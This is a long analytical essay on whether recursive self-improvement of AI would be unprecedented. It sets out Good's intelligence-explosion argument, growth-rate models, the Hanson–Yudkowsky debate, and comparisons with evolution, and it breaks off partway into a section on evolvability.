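# Would Recursive Self-Improvement Be Unprecedented? AI Compared with Evolution and Earlier Technologies

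## What recursive self-improvement is and what would count as new

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which artificial intelligence (AI) helps to make better AI, which is then better at making the next. Computer scientists have written about the idea since the 1950s. Economists and philosophers later joined them, mostly because RSI might lead to a rapid, escalating rise in machine intelligence, which the British statistician I. J. Good named an "intelligence explosion". Many people who discuss RSI say it would be unprecedented, though they disagree about what would follow from that. Evolution produced minds without having one, toolmakers have long used their tools to make better tools, and engineers have designed new computers on old ones for decades. Whether RSI would break with these precedents depends on which feature of it a person means.

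### Good's argument

Most people start from a short argument in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine would be better at it than people are and could design a machine better than itself. That machine could design a still better one, and so on, until human intelligence was far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Some quotations omit this condition, but *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent* (Connolly, Althaus and Skipper) gives the full sentence. Good also thought it more likely than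 not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did, but the argument does not depend on the date.

The earlier *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959) requires only that the machine be good enough for people to use it to design a better one, not that it outdo people at everything. This weaker condition is the one that matters, because a system that designed excellent AI would start the loop even if it wrote poetry badly.

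The early steps of Good's argument hold up. If the first machine is about the best that people can build, and it surpasses people at building machines, then it can build something better than itself. Good wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but he left open how much better each successor would be. Suppose the second machine beats the first by 10 points on some scale, the third beats the second by 5, the fourth beats the third by 2.5, and so on. The improvements continue forever, but the total gain never passes 20 points, so there is no explosion.

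The philosopher David Chalmers later gave a more formal version of Good's argument that fills the gap with an assumption. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey of the field, describes this assumption as the proportionality thesis, which says that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design the next system. The argument works if the thesis is true, but that is an empirical question that no definition of "ultraintelligent" can settle. Good's argument therefore gives a reason to expect a loop, but much less reason to expect any particular speed.

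### From assistant to sole researcher

Definitions of RSI differ in how much of the work the machine has to do. The philosopher Toby Ord uses the broadest definition. His paper *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026), which the research organisation Forethought published in August 2026, applies the term to everything from people doing almost all of the work to AI doing all of it. His definition covers both an AI system that rewrites its own files and one that builds an entirely new system, and it includes loops in which improvement peters out.

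Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes the two ends of this range. At one end, AI systems help human researchers by writing code, analysing research papers and generating training data. At the other, they handle the whole cycle, from choosing the research question to testing the finished system. AI systems already provide the first kind of help. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao et al., 2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 OpenAI was logging 3.1 workdays of agent runtime for every human workday in its research organisation.

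Yampolskiy is stricter, and distinguishes three kinds of software that might be called "self-improving". Some software modifies itself without getting better, such as a computer virus that rewrites its code to escape detection. Other software improves itself by tuning its settings with a fixed method. Recursive self-improvement requires a system that gets "better at getting better". On this view, a team of human scientists with ever better AI tools does not really count as self-improving, because the scientists don't change. Yampolskiy calls this kind of mixed-team progress "indirect" recursive improvement, and reserves "direct" for a system that makes all the changes itself.

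The word "self" is also unclear. If each version replaces most of the previous version's code, it is not obvious what has improved itself. Yampolskiy suggests avoiding this question by speaking of a system that creates a different system, one better at achieving the same goals. This description fits how companies make AI in practice, since a new model is usually a successor rather than an edited copy.

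The broad definition is easy to satisfy. When one programmer at an AI company accepts one useful suggestion from a chatbot, that is a small piece of RSI in Ord's sense. RSI has therefore already started by this definition, but almost nothing follows from that. It is more useful to ask how much of the improver its own output can change, where the improver is whatever does the improving in a given case, such as natural selection, an engineer, a tool or an AI system. In a laboratory where people work with AI, the improver is the people and the software together, and only the software changes much from one round to the next. As AI takes over more of the work, the improver's output can change a larger part of the improver.

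### Ingredient, structure and rate

Someone who calls RSI unprecedented may mean that it has a new ingredient, a machine as the designer. Or they may mean that it has a new structure, a loop in which the designer's output changes the part that does the designing. Or they may just mean that it has a new rate, with progress faster than any before it.

Any of these can hold without the others. A program that designs better aircraft wings is a machine designer, but the wings don't improve the program. If scientists found a drug that made them smarter, and being smarter helped them find a stronger one, they would have the loop without a machine. And a government that spent a hundred times the usual amount on fusion research might get record progress from ordinary physicists working as they usually do.

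A system can also have this recursive structure but improve at a disappointing rate. Yampolskiy's example is a program that optimises other programs for speed. To use illustrative figures, applying it to its own source code might make it 20% more efficient, a second application might add 3%, and after a few more the gain would be zero. The gains fade because each pass makes the optimiser faster without changing its method, so it soon runs out of improvements that method can find.

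A difference in kind is a difference in how a process works, while a difference of degree is the same process running faster or on a larger scale. A record rate is therefore a difference of degree, even if it is alarming. Ord points out that if RSI only made the existing trend run ten times as fast, each year would bring a decade of progress, with many of the same dangers, but the shape of the curve would not change.

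A machine designer is not by itself a new structure. It matters chiefly because it lets the improvement loop include the designer, which human designers have not been able to do with themselves. An engineer cannot redesign their own brain and hand a copy to a colleague, but people or other programs can copy software at once and edit it quickly, two of the advantages on Yampolskiy's list. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, an early attempt to put dates on the process, Solomonoff (1985) argued that training the first very intelligent machine is expensive but training the second is cheap, because the contents of memory can be transferred from one to the other.

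### How fast a loop can grow

Most mathematical models of RSI come down to one equation:

dA/dt = kA^r

A is a measure of AI capability, and dA/dt is the speed at which it is rising. The constant k sets the pace, and the returns exponent, r, sets how strongly capability feeds back into its own growth. When r is 1, doubling A doubles the speed of progress, and growth is exponential. When r is below 1, doubling A less than doubles the speed, so A keeps rising but its percentage growth rate falls. When r is above 1, doubling A more than doubles the speed, so the percentage growth rate rises with A. The curve is then a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date, a point mathematicians call a singularity.

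Suppose A starts at 1 and k is 0.1 per year. After t years, the equation gives A = (1 + t/20)² for r = 0.5, A = e^(t/10) for r = 1, and A = 1/(1 − t/20)² for r = 1.5.

| Year | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 15 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 19 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 20 | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |

After five years, the highest figure in the table is only about 14% above the lowest. Measurements of AI capability are rough, so an observer at year 5 could easily mistake any of these worlds for another. Ord goes further and argues that no finite stretch of measurements can confirm or rule out a singularity unless one already knows the form of the equation, because a singularity depends on the whole curve.

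In a standard economic account of why research slows down, progress depends on the number of researchers raised to a power λ and on A raised to the power 1 − β. The exponent λ allows for researchers duplicating each other's work, and β reflects diminishing returns, since the easy ideas are found first and each further improvement takes more effort than the last. With a fixed number of human researchers, r is 1 − β, which is below 1, so growth is slower than exponential.

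If AI systems do the research on a fixed stock of computers, and A measures how efficiently those systems run, then doubling A doubles the number of AI researchers the computers can support. The size of the research workforce, previously set outside the loop, now depends on A. This adds λ to the exponent, making it 1 + λ − β. Diminishing returns remain, but the exponent exceeds 1 whenever λ is larger than β. The economics paper *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026) adds two more effects that counter diminishing returns. Research in one field raises productivity in others, and higher output pays for further research.

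Li and colleagues illustrate their own model with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which gives an exponent of 1.39, but they don't offer these values as a forecast. They also use r for the ratio λ/β, a different quantity that passes 1 under the same condition, so values of r from different papers may not be comparable.

Choosing what A measures is a deeper problem. Many recent models use efficiency because it is easier to define than intelligence, but Ord points out that such models describe an explosion of labour, not of intelligence. The same progress can also look different on different scales. Chess programs have improved at a roughly steady pace in Elo points, the usual rating for chess players. But Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, so the same programs have improved exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Because both descriptions are correct, a claim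 that progress is speeding up means little unless it specifies the measure.

Hardly anyone takes the infinity literally. Solomonoff wrote that infinities of this kind usually show that the equations are breaking down. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), expects frictions to bend the curve into an S-shape well before the singularity, and says that nobody knows where the bend will come. If the ceiling is many orders of magnitude up, a hyperbola could still fit most of the growth before failing near the top.

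### Generation time

In practice, improvement comes in rounds, although the growth equation treats it as continuous. A company trains a model, the model helps with research, and the results go into the next model. Ord calls the length of one round the generation time, a term from the study of populations, diseases and nuclear chain reactions. In AI, a round can take seconds to rewrite the software around a model, months to improve how the model itself is trained, or decades to develop a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* ranks the loops in the same order, with software the quickest and chip production the slowest.

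The mathematics changes if improvement arrives in rounds rather than continuously. With r = 2, k = 1 and A starting at 1, continuous growth takes A to infinity after one unit of time. If improvement instead arrives in rounds that each take one unit of time and add A² to A, the sequence is 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, 3,263,442, and so on. This grows faster than any exponential, but A is finite at every date because only a finite number of rounds have happened by then and each adds a finite amount.

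The central result of *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* generalises this. In a loop that works in rounds, capability reaches infinity at a finite date only if it grows without limit over the rounds and infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time. Larger gains per round cannot make up for failing the second condition, and rounds that shrink towards zero length can still fail it. For example, rounds of 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/3 year, 1/4 year and so on have no limit to their total length, so there is no singularity. Rounds of 1/2 year, 1/4 year, 1/8 year and so on add up to one year, so even a small fixed gain per round is enough to produce one.

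Ord adapts a simple example from Solomonoff. Suppose computing speed doubles in two years, and AI systems running on those computers do all the research behind the next doubling. They now think twice as fast, so that doubling takes one year. The next takes half a year, the one after that a quarter, and so on. These times add up to four years (2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4), at which point the speed would be infinite.

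If rounds have a floor of three months, perhaps because a factory needs that long to make the chips, the first four doublings still take 24, 12, 6 and 3 months. The speed at year 3.75 is still 16 times its starting level, and until then nobody could tell the two cases apart by watching the speed. The fifth doubling, which would have taken six weeks, now takes three months, so at year 4 the speed is 32 times its starting level instead of infinite. After that it doubles four times a year, reaching 512 times its starting level at year 5 and 8,192 times at year 6. This growth is very fast, but it is ordinary exponential growth.

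With the floor in place, the outcome depends on the gain per round. Equal proportional gains, as in the doubling example, produce exponential growth. For growth to be faster than any exponential, the proportional gains must increase from round to round, as they do in the series 1, 2, 6, 42. Li and colleagues reach a similar result by starting from a smooth equation with r above 1 and adding a fixed delay before each improvement reaches the research workforce. Any delay removes the singularity. With a delay of three months and the values of λ and β above, the logarithm of A doubles about every 6.4 months, so a capability score with ten digits would have about twenty digits half a year later. Their proof does not cover a system that also has an instant feedback channel, but it is hard to think of a real system that has one.

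Solomonoff's own model was more complicated than the version now named after him. It assumes that the cost of computing halves every four years, that money buys artificial researchers to work alongside human ones, and that the halving speeds up as the research community grows. If a year's spending, at starting prices, buys machines equal to the whole human computer science community, the model reaches infinity after 4.62 years. With a tenth of that spending it takes 11.11 years, and with a hundredth it takes 21.51. Cutting the budget a hundredfold therefore makes the wait less than five times as long. This result depends on there being no minimum time for a round.

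Ord thinks there is likely a floor on how short the rounds can get, because the quickest loops affect only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research. On his account, progress is exponential at first, at the speed of human research. It becomes faster than exponential only while automation is shortening the rounds. Once the rounds reach the floor, progress is exponential again but much faster than before, and it levels off as capability nears some ceiling.

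### Four questions for any precedent

Evolution, machine tools and AI laboratories seem to have little in common, but the argument so far suggests what to ask about each.

1. Does the output improve the improver? This is the test of structure. A process can turn out better and better products for centuries while whatever makes them stays the same.

2. What part of the improver stays fixed? Few loops reach everything. In the self-optimising program the method stayed fixed and the gains died out. In a laboratory full of AI tools, the fixed part is mostly the people.

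3. How long does one round take, and can it get shorter? Generation time decides whether growth can keep accelerating, and a loop with a large gain per round may still be slow if each round lasts a human lifetime.

4. Did progress speed up, hold steady or fade? This corresponds to a returns exponent above, at or below 1, and the answer has to come with a statement of what somebody measured, for the reason that the chess ratings make clear.

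## What the lack of a precedent would show

People who agree that nothing like recursive self-improvement has ever happened draw different conclusions from this. Some say that past rates of progress don't limit how fast it could go. Others say it should be doubted until someone produces good evidence for it, and others say only that nobody can forecast it. Some people reject the premise because they think people and machines have been improving each other all along. Any argument that starts from the lack of a precedent is a no-precedence argument, whatever its conclusion.

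The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated several of these positions in a long series of blog posts in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. "Foom" was their word for an AI improving its own abilities very quickly. They agreed that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century, but disagreed about whether a single hand-coded AI would go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, suddenly and without warning. Hanson put the chance of this below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

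### Trends and their causes

Yudkowsky's argument is easiest to see with Moore's law, the long trend of exponential growth in computing power. Human engineers had kept the trend going for decades, with brains that ran at the same speed throughout. If minds running a million times faster took over the engineering, extending the old trend would no longer be a safe way to predict progress, because its cause would have changed. Yudkowsky was confident that progress would then speed up, but he gave no figure, and he allowed that computing power might "spike to the limits of physics and then stop forever".

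This example rests on a view about when different forecasting methods work. When engineers know exactly how each part behaves, they can calculate an unprecedented outcome, such as the path of the first moon rocket. When a project resembles many earlier ones, their record usually predicts its outcome better than a detailed plan does, because planners are too optimistic. Yudkowsky thought that neither method works when the underlying causes change and nobody can model the new ones precisely, and that a forecaster can then only think through the mechanism and draw rough conclusions where the reasons heavily favor one side.

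Yudkowsky put self-improving AI in this last category. Natural selection produced human brains, and human brains produced technology, but technology has not redesigned the brain's basic methods of learning and thinking. A self-improving AI would use its own methods to redesign those same methods. He therefore thought that nobody could extrapolate from evolution and human technology to such an AI, just as nobody could work out how a bird would fly above the atmosphere by watching it fly below.

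If the causes do change in this way, past growth rates are not a ceiling on future ones. This reasoning implies that growth would be faster, but not how much faster or for how long. Yudkowsky accepted this limit when he wrote about Moore's law. His later claim that a self-improving AI would either stall or explode goes well beyond what this reasoning supports.

### *Surprised by Brains*

Yudkowsky knew that predictions of this kind sound absurd, and he wrote a dialogue about that, *Surprised by Brains*. In it, two agents who have watched the universe up to the appearance of early humans, but have never seen an intelligence, argue about what these new creatures might do. One of them, Believer, points out that evolution needs hundreds of thousands of years to build a complex adaptation, and expects brains with language to build complex machines in millennia, or even centuries.

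Skeptic objects that there is no evidence for this. Animal brains have existed for hundreds of millions of years without doing anything of the kind, and a hand axe is much less impressive than a dividing cell. Skeptic also argues that there must be a law of diminishing returns, and asks how brains would make anything without access to ribosomes, the molecular machines that build proteins. Believer can only reply that brains will think of a way, and Skeptic accuses Believer of treating them as "magic fairy dust".

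Skeptic also argues that chimpanzees share 95% of their genome with the hominids, so they should be about 95% as good at trading ideas, and the two should advance together. Believer suspects that a small difference in brains might produce a large difference in results and offers several possible reasons, but cannot say which is right.

Most of Skeptic's points are sensible given what the two of them have seen, but Skeptic's conclusion is badly wrong. Even Believer is too timid, predicting at most that in a billion years, more highly evolved brains might design a machine with a thousand parts in as little as ten years.

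In the dialogue, Skeptic complains that nothing like this has happened before. Believer responds with the example of the first replicator, the molecule or set of molecules that started life by copying itself. It had no precedent either, and anyone who had seen only stars and rocks would have dismissed the idea that an animal like a squirrel could exist. So an unprecedented process has had enormous effects at least once before.

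One reader asked how the dialogue was anything more than a surface analogy. Yudkowsky agreed that it was a surface analogy and added, "If it proved anything, the debate would have just ended." He said its main purpose was to counter absurdity bias, the habit of rejecting an idea because it sounds ridiculous. He also admitted that he was choosing his analogies using knowledge they did not contain. Another reader pointed out that the dialogue shows that radical change is possible but not that it is probable.

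The dialogue persuades partly because the reader already knows that Believer was right. Someone could write a nearly identical dialogue about putting a nuclear reactor in every home, in which Believer promises limitless power, Skeptic has never seen such a thing, and Skeptic is right. The original dialogue is a good answer to the claim that an intelligence explosion cannot happen because it would be unprecedented, but it doesn't show how likely one is.

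Chimpanzees could not copy whatever changed in human brains, because useful genes cannot pass between species. People do copy each other's innovations, which has limited the advantage of innovating first. Whether one AI could leave all the others behind would therefore depend on how easily its improvements spread to the others, which is a separate question from how fast it improves.

### Novelty as a reason for doubt

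Hanson drew nearly the opposite lesson from a missing precedent. He thinks people should analyse new things with concepts that many researchers have already tested on known cases, and be wary of concepts newly invented for the purpose. For self-improving AI, he would take most of the tested concepts from the economics of growth, the field that has done most to study how a large system's general abilities expand.

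In *Foom Debate, Again*, Hanson accepts that an AI's ability to change its own design would be a new factor in the world. But he counts many dozens of factors that have appeared, disappeared or changed in importance over the last few million years, while growth sped up greatly, suddenly and lastingly only three times, with the arrival of humans, farming and industry. He therefore considers one more factor unlikely to cause another such speedup, unless tested concepts show that it is special. He calls the evidence from these three events useful but weak.

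The computer scientist Edward Felten raised a different difficulty in a January 2018 post for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. He wrote that people who predict a singularity have to explain why it "hasn't happened already". The post does not develop the point, but the challenge is fair. Engineers have been using their tools to make better tools for centuries without causing an explosion, so anyone predicting one must name something that these earlier loops lacked. Yudkowsky can answer that the engineers' brains stayed the same. That would explain why the earlier loops were slow, but it does not show that a loop without this restriction would be fast.

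Felten also questioned whether more intelligent machines would be much better at designing machines. For more than 30 years, chess programs gained rating points at a steady pace while their computing power and algorithms improved exponentially. If machine design is like chess, the speed of progress might rise only with the logarithm of intelligence. A machine that scored 1,000 on some scale would then make progress just three times as fast as one that scored 10, and intelligence would grow only slightly faster than linearly. The chess record is weaker evidence than it seems, because chess ratings are logarithmic. But Felten claimed only that such diminishing returns were plausible, which is enough to rule out the word "unquestionably" in Good's argument.

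*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argues that the intelligence explosion is still just a theoretical possibility, because after sixty years of effort and hundreds of billions of dollars, no system has shown "sustained, open-ended, autonomous self-improvement". But Good's argument concerns what happens once a machine is good enough at designing AI. For most of those sixty years no machine was, so believers and doubters alike would have predicted no explosion. The long wait suggests that building such a machine is hard, but it is little evidence about what would happen afterwards.

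In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman compares self-improving AI with the attempt to make life from ordinary chemicals. He published the essay in October, a month after OpenAI had used as many as 10,000 AI agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. He does not regard such results as a step towards an intelligence explosion, because the problems and the concepts for attacking them already existed. He thinks the great advances in science came from new concepts, and asks what an AI would have to optimise to discover calculus or the theory of evolution.

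The comparison with life is about autonomy. After seventy years of work, chemists can make many of a cell's components but cannot get them to sustain one another. Reactions that work separately can fail in the same test tube. Yet living cells are known to be possible. Klainerman argues that self-improving AI would be an entirely new kind of system "with no known counterpart in the physical world", that it ought therefore to be harder still, and that those who predict an explosion should have to explain how it would work.

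Improving components under human direction is different from running the whole process without people, but a laboratory can move from one to the other by handing its research over to machines one task at a time while people fill the gaps. Chemists trying to build a cell can't work this way, because a cell is useless until nearly everything in it works. The lack of a natural counterpart is not a strong objection in itself. Nothing in nature resembled a moon rocket, but engineers could still predict its path because they had a good theory of every part. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI research responds to better AI researchers, which is a better reason for doubt than novelty.

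### No data to fit

For forecasters, the missing precedent is mostly a practical problem. Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence: more computing power and data, new kinds of algorithm, large groups of AI agents working together, and recursive improvement. Only the first has a record that forecasters can extrapolate from. For recursive improvement, they find "no historic precedent to fit forecast-models" and say capabilities could explode, taper out fairly quickly, or do anything in between.

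Genewein and colleagues compare recursive self-improvement with human evolution in detail, so they do not mean that nothing resembles it. They lack a series of measurements like those used to estimate growth in computing power. The amount of computing a dollar buys has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year for six decades. Over the past decade, spending on hardware has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year, and better algorithms have added a factor of about 3. Multiplied together, these come to 11.25, which Genewein and colleagues round down to a tenfold increase each year in "effective compute", the computing power that a fixed set of algorithms would need to do as well.

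Even with good data, errors in an estimated growth rate compound quickly. Tenfold annual growth multiplies a quantity by ten billion over ten years. Fivefold growth would multiply it by about ten million, and twentyfold growth by about ten trillion. If the estimated rate could be off by a factor of two in either direction, the forecast for the end of the decade is uncertain by a factor of a million. For recursive improvement, forecasters do not even know the shape of the growth curve.

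As a remedy, Genewein and colleagues suggest measuring the loop as it starts up and looking for regularities that would let people predict its later course. *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a research roadmap from November 2026, explains that this would be difficult because a system may get better at improving itself for a few generations without going on to accelerate. Researchers would have to track the gain in each generation together with the time and resources it took and whether progress in AI research carried over to other abilities.

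Uncertainty of this kind is no more a reason for caution about fast scenarios than about slow ones. It also does not make every outcome equally likely. A forecaster still needs a reason to put more weight on one part of the range between fast and slow than on another.

### Denying that the loop is new

Tim Tyler, a writer on evolution and technology, thinks the intelligence explosion is already under way. *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now* dates its start to the origin of animal brains. Tyler says the largest brains have grown exponentially since the Cambrian period, and computers and networks have since extended what brains can do. Nobody could design a modern processor without a computer, so on this view networks of humans and machines, rather than humans alone, design today's machines. Both the machines and the networks are improving. Tyler says machines will keep taking over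 from people one kind of task at a time, with no future moment at which the explosion begins.

This is partly a matter of definition. Tyler defines an explosion as exponential growth from a chain reaction. Good meant something that would leave human intelligence far behind. Slow exponential growth can continue for a very long time without doing that. Felten gives the example of a savings account that pays 1% a year, which grows exponentially but never makes its owner suddenly rich.

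The disagreement about fixed parts is more substantial. Yudkowsky said that brains had never fed back into the design of brains. Tyler answered that they had, through sexual selection, because animals use their brains to choose mates and those choices affect the brains of the next generation. Yudkowsky replied that this only changes which traits natural selection favours. He asked readers to imagine a cavewoman falling in love with a man because she foresaw that a slight mutation in his visual cortex, useless in itself, would make better mutations possible later. Nobody chooses a mate for that reason, so brains did influence later brains, as Tyler says, but without any understanding of how a brain works. An AI engineer would have at least some understanding of AI.

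In a related argument, the philosopher Magnus Vinding writes in *When Machines Improve Machines* that the most advanced tools of each period have always helped to build the next ones, and that human ingenuity is one component among many in that process. He cites the software engineer Ramez Naam's example of Intel, which designs its new chips on computers that contain its old ones. Vinding doubts that programmers are the main bottleneck in making better machines. Even with a million times as many agents writing software, he says, other bottlenecks would soon appear, such as chip production and energy. In his view, whether intelligence can explode therefore depends on whether the whole economy can, and he sees little sign of that in recent growth figures.

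A continuous process can still change speed sharply. Suppose machines can do their share of each round of AI research almost instantly, so a round takes only as long as the work left to people. If people do half the work, measured by the time it would take them, the round takes half as long as it would if they did everything. Handing over that first half doubles the speed, while cutting people's share from a tenth to a hundredth multiplies it by ten. Machines could take over tasks at a steady rate, as Tyler expects, and most of the acceleration would still come near the end.

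Vinding's point about bottlenecks is a good reply to this. If chip factories and power stations take up a tenth of the time in each round and cannot go any faster, the speed can never rise more than tenfold, however little people contribute. Together, the two calculations show that what remains slow once people no longer do the work matters more than whether machines have helped before.

Someone can also believe in continuity and still expect a singularity. Like Tyler, *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) describes biological and technological evolution as recursive improvement processes that build new abilities out of existing parts. It then concludes that these processes will lead to a technological singularity. Whether recursive self-improvement is unprecedented does not settle how fast it will happen.

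### Choosing the comparison

All of these arguments depend on a reference class, the set of past cases that a forecaster considers similar enough to the new one to predict from. Hanson observed during the debate that people can describe any new thing as either completely new or another example of something familiar, depending on which features they emphasise. Both descriptions are true, so the forecaster has to judge which features matter for the question.

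He illustrated this with a hammer. Its weight and volume matter to someone who has to carry it, while its colour and texture matter to someone who wants to hang it on a wall as decoration. A painted mask might be very similar to the hammer as decoration but irrelevant to whether the hammer is a burden to carry. Hanson wants to understand sudden, lasting increases in the world's overall rate of growth, and he thinks the three earlier increases are the best comparisons for that purpose.

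Yudkowsky objected that history fits too many patterns for this to decide anything. In a passage that Hanson later quoted, he complained of "reference class tennis", in which each side keeps returning to its favourite comparison. He wrote that the number of possible analogies is unlimited and that everyone has a different one. During the 2008 debate, he argued that calling brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI all "singularities" came close to assuming the conclusion.

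He preferred to reason from causes, and gave the example of Socrates, who died after drinking hemlock. One person might predict the death because others who drank hemlock had died. Another might predict it from knowing how the poison acts on nerves and muscles. The second method could work for a poison that nobody had swallowed before. Likewise, nobody could have predicted life by comparing it with earlier events, but someone who knew how atoms behave could in principle have worked out what would happen once a molecule began to copy itself.

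Hanson answered that he had never claimed there was one true analogy, and he gave a 25 to 50 percent chance that the earlier pattern of growth would not continue. He argued that Yudkowsky's concepts lacked the record of usefulness that some other concepts have. Yudkowsky found it hard to think of a historical case in which reasoning about causes had competed with extrapolating a trend, let alone won.

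The choice greatly affects the base rate, as a rough calculation shows. If Hanson's "many dozens" of factors come to 60, and three of them set off a lasting acceleration, the base rate is 5%. Yudkowsky would count only changes in the basic structure of whatever does the improving, and his main examples are the origin of natural selection and the arrival of humans. Both transformed the planet, so his base rate is two out of two. Neither figure is very reliable. The first assumes that the ability to redesign oneself is an average factor, which Yudkowsky denies. The second comes from a list of famous successes, which could easily omit structural changes that had little effect because they would be hard to notice.

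Each method therefore depends on the other. Tested concepts are useful only if the new case shares the features they describe, and checking this requires examining the causes. Causal reasoning must in turn be checked against known cases, since a plausible account of a mechanism can leave out the factor that slows it down.

### "Flatline or blow up"

Yudkowsky did offer one causal argument for an explosion. If a labourer pushes a wheelbarrow at a constant speed, a graph of its position is a straight line. If the wheelbarrow moves faster the farther it has gone, the graph becomes an exponential. He thought self-improving AI would change the history of progress in a similar way. Evolution had improved brains, and brains had advanced science. If the results of science now improved whatever was doing the science, progress would feed back on itself. The curve should then "either flatline or blow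 up", and only a precisely tuned law of diminishing returns could produce anything gentler, a possibility he called an "extremely narrow soft takeoff keyhole".

The growth equation supports only part of this. Exactly exponential growth requires a returns exponent of exactly 1, which would be a coincidence. But capability still grows when the exponent is below 1, and growth curves with exponents close to 1 diverge slowly. If capability starts at 1 and initially grows at 10% a year, then after 20 years it reaches about 6.2 with an exponent of 0.9, 7.4 with an exponent of 1, and 9.3 with an exponent of 1.1. With an exponent of 1.1, the singularity comes 100 years after the start. Over a human lifetime, then, a fairly wide range of exponents avoids both stagnation and a singularity.

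Phil Goetz, a reader who followed the debate, called the claim the most important and controversial in Yudkowsky's argument and asked for better support. He thought the intuition was convincing only if no part of the process had negative feedback, meaning nothing that resists progress more strongly as it speeds up, which seemed unlikely to him.

Yudkowsky challenged him to name a plausible example other than diminishing returns, which Yudkowsky thought the historical record had nearly ruled out. He offered one himself, suggesting that human economies might grow faster if governments and bureaucracies did not add obstacles whenever times were good. But he attributed such obstacles to human stupidity and conflicting incentives, which an AI would not share. He asked why the AI wouldn't just get rid of any other brake that appeared.

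This answer is reasonable for brakes that consist of bad decisions, but much less convincing for physical ones. Genewein and colleagues point out that even researchers who think at superhuman speed must wait for their experiments to finish, and that the experiments may need to keep growing. Better chips also take time to manufacture, whoever designs them. Testing may be another brake, because recursive self-improvement requires a way to tell whether each new system is better than the last, and nobody knows how to measure general ability well beyond the human level. A cleverer AI might weaken these brakes by needing fewer experiments and devising better tests, but it would take a separate argument to show that it would remove them.

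Diminishing returns also remain possible. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping Moore's law going now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Progress can stay steady despite steeply diminishing returns if the number of researchers keeps rising. Genewein and colleagues add that a laboratory might multiply its artificial researchers by 18 within hours or weeks. This would offset a large increase in difficulty, but not indefinitely if the stock of computers stayed fixed.

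Yudkowsky agreed with critics that any growth must eventually hit a limit, but said he would still count his prediction of an intelligence explosion as correct if the limit were far above anything people now think of as normal. To refute him, critics therefore need to show that the limit is low, or that something slows progress long before it gets there.

### What follows from novelty alone

Suppose a forecaster is 90% sure, based on past trends, that AI progress over the next ten years will stay between half and twice its present pace. The forecaster then learns that AI will take over the research, which will change the cause of the trend. The forecaster should now be less than 90% sure, but can't tell from the lack of a precedent alone how much of the lost probability should go above the range and how much below. To decide that, the forecaster needs to know something about the mechanism,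 such as whether better researchers will find enough new ideas to offset the growing difficulty of finding them.

Novelty therefore weakens forecasts of both slow and fast progress. It counts as much against economists who expect growth to continue at its usual few per cent a year as against enthusiasts who extrapolate an accelerating historical trend beyond the arrival of superintelligence. Yudkowsky criticised the second kind of forecast, although he expected very rapid progress himself.

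What we can infer from the lack of a precedent also depends on what is new. If the only change is that a machine now does an engineer's work at the same speed and cost, the old trend may continue. Extrapolation fails when the change affects whatever produced the trend.

Felten and Klainerman are right that people who confidently predict an explosion need to explain how it would work. But people who are confident that there will be no explosion also need to explain why, and the lack of a precedent is not enough. Hanson's estimate of less than 1% is easier to defend because it applies to a very specific scenario, in which one hand-coded system rises suddenly and without warning. Each added detail makes a scenario less likely, whether or not it has a precedent. The broader claim that AI will greatly speed up its own development has fewer details, so it needs a separate estimate.

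## Biological evolution and its power to improve its own search

Evolution is the oldest process known to produce better designs, and people who expect an intelligence explosion and people who doubt one both cite it. Its products have obviously improved, but it is much less clear whether natural selection has ever improved its own process.

### How natural selection searches

Natural selection requires that individuals differ, that offspring resemble their parents, and that some of the differences affect how many offspring survive. The process works without anything understanding what those differences do. Suppose one bacterium in a million carries a mutation that lets it leave 10% more descendants per generation than the rest. The ratio of mutants to non-mutants then grows by 10% a generation, and mutants become the majority after about 145 generations.

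Mutations are random in the sense that a change is not more likely to occur because it would be useful. Mutation produces variants, most of them useless or harmful, and selection keeps the few that work. The improvement therefore comes from this search through variants, not from the organisms it produces. How well the search works depends on how often genes mutate, how parents' genes combine, and how a changed gene affects the body. Genes influence all of these, so evolution could in principle improve its own search. Biologists call the capacity to produce useful heritable variation evolvability.

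### Mutation, sex and development

Cells have enzymes that find and repair errors in newly copied DNA. A mutation that disables one of these enzymes turns its carrier into a "mutator", which produces far more mutations of every kind.

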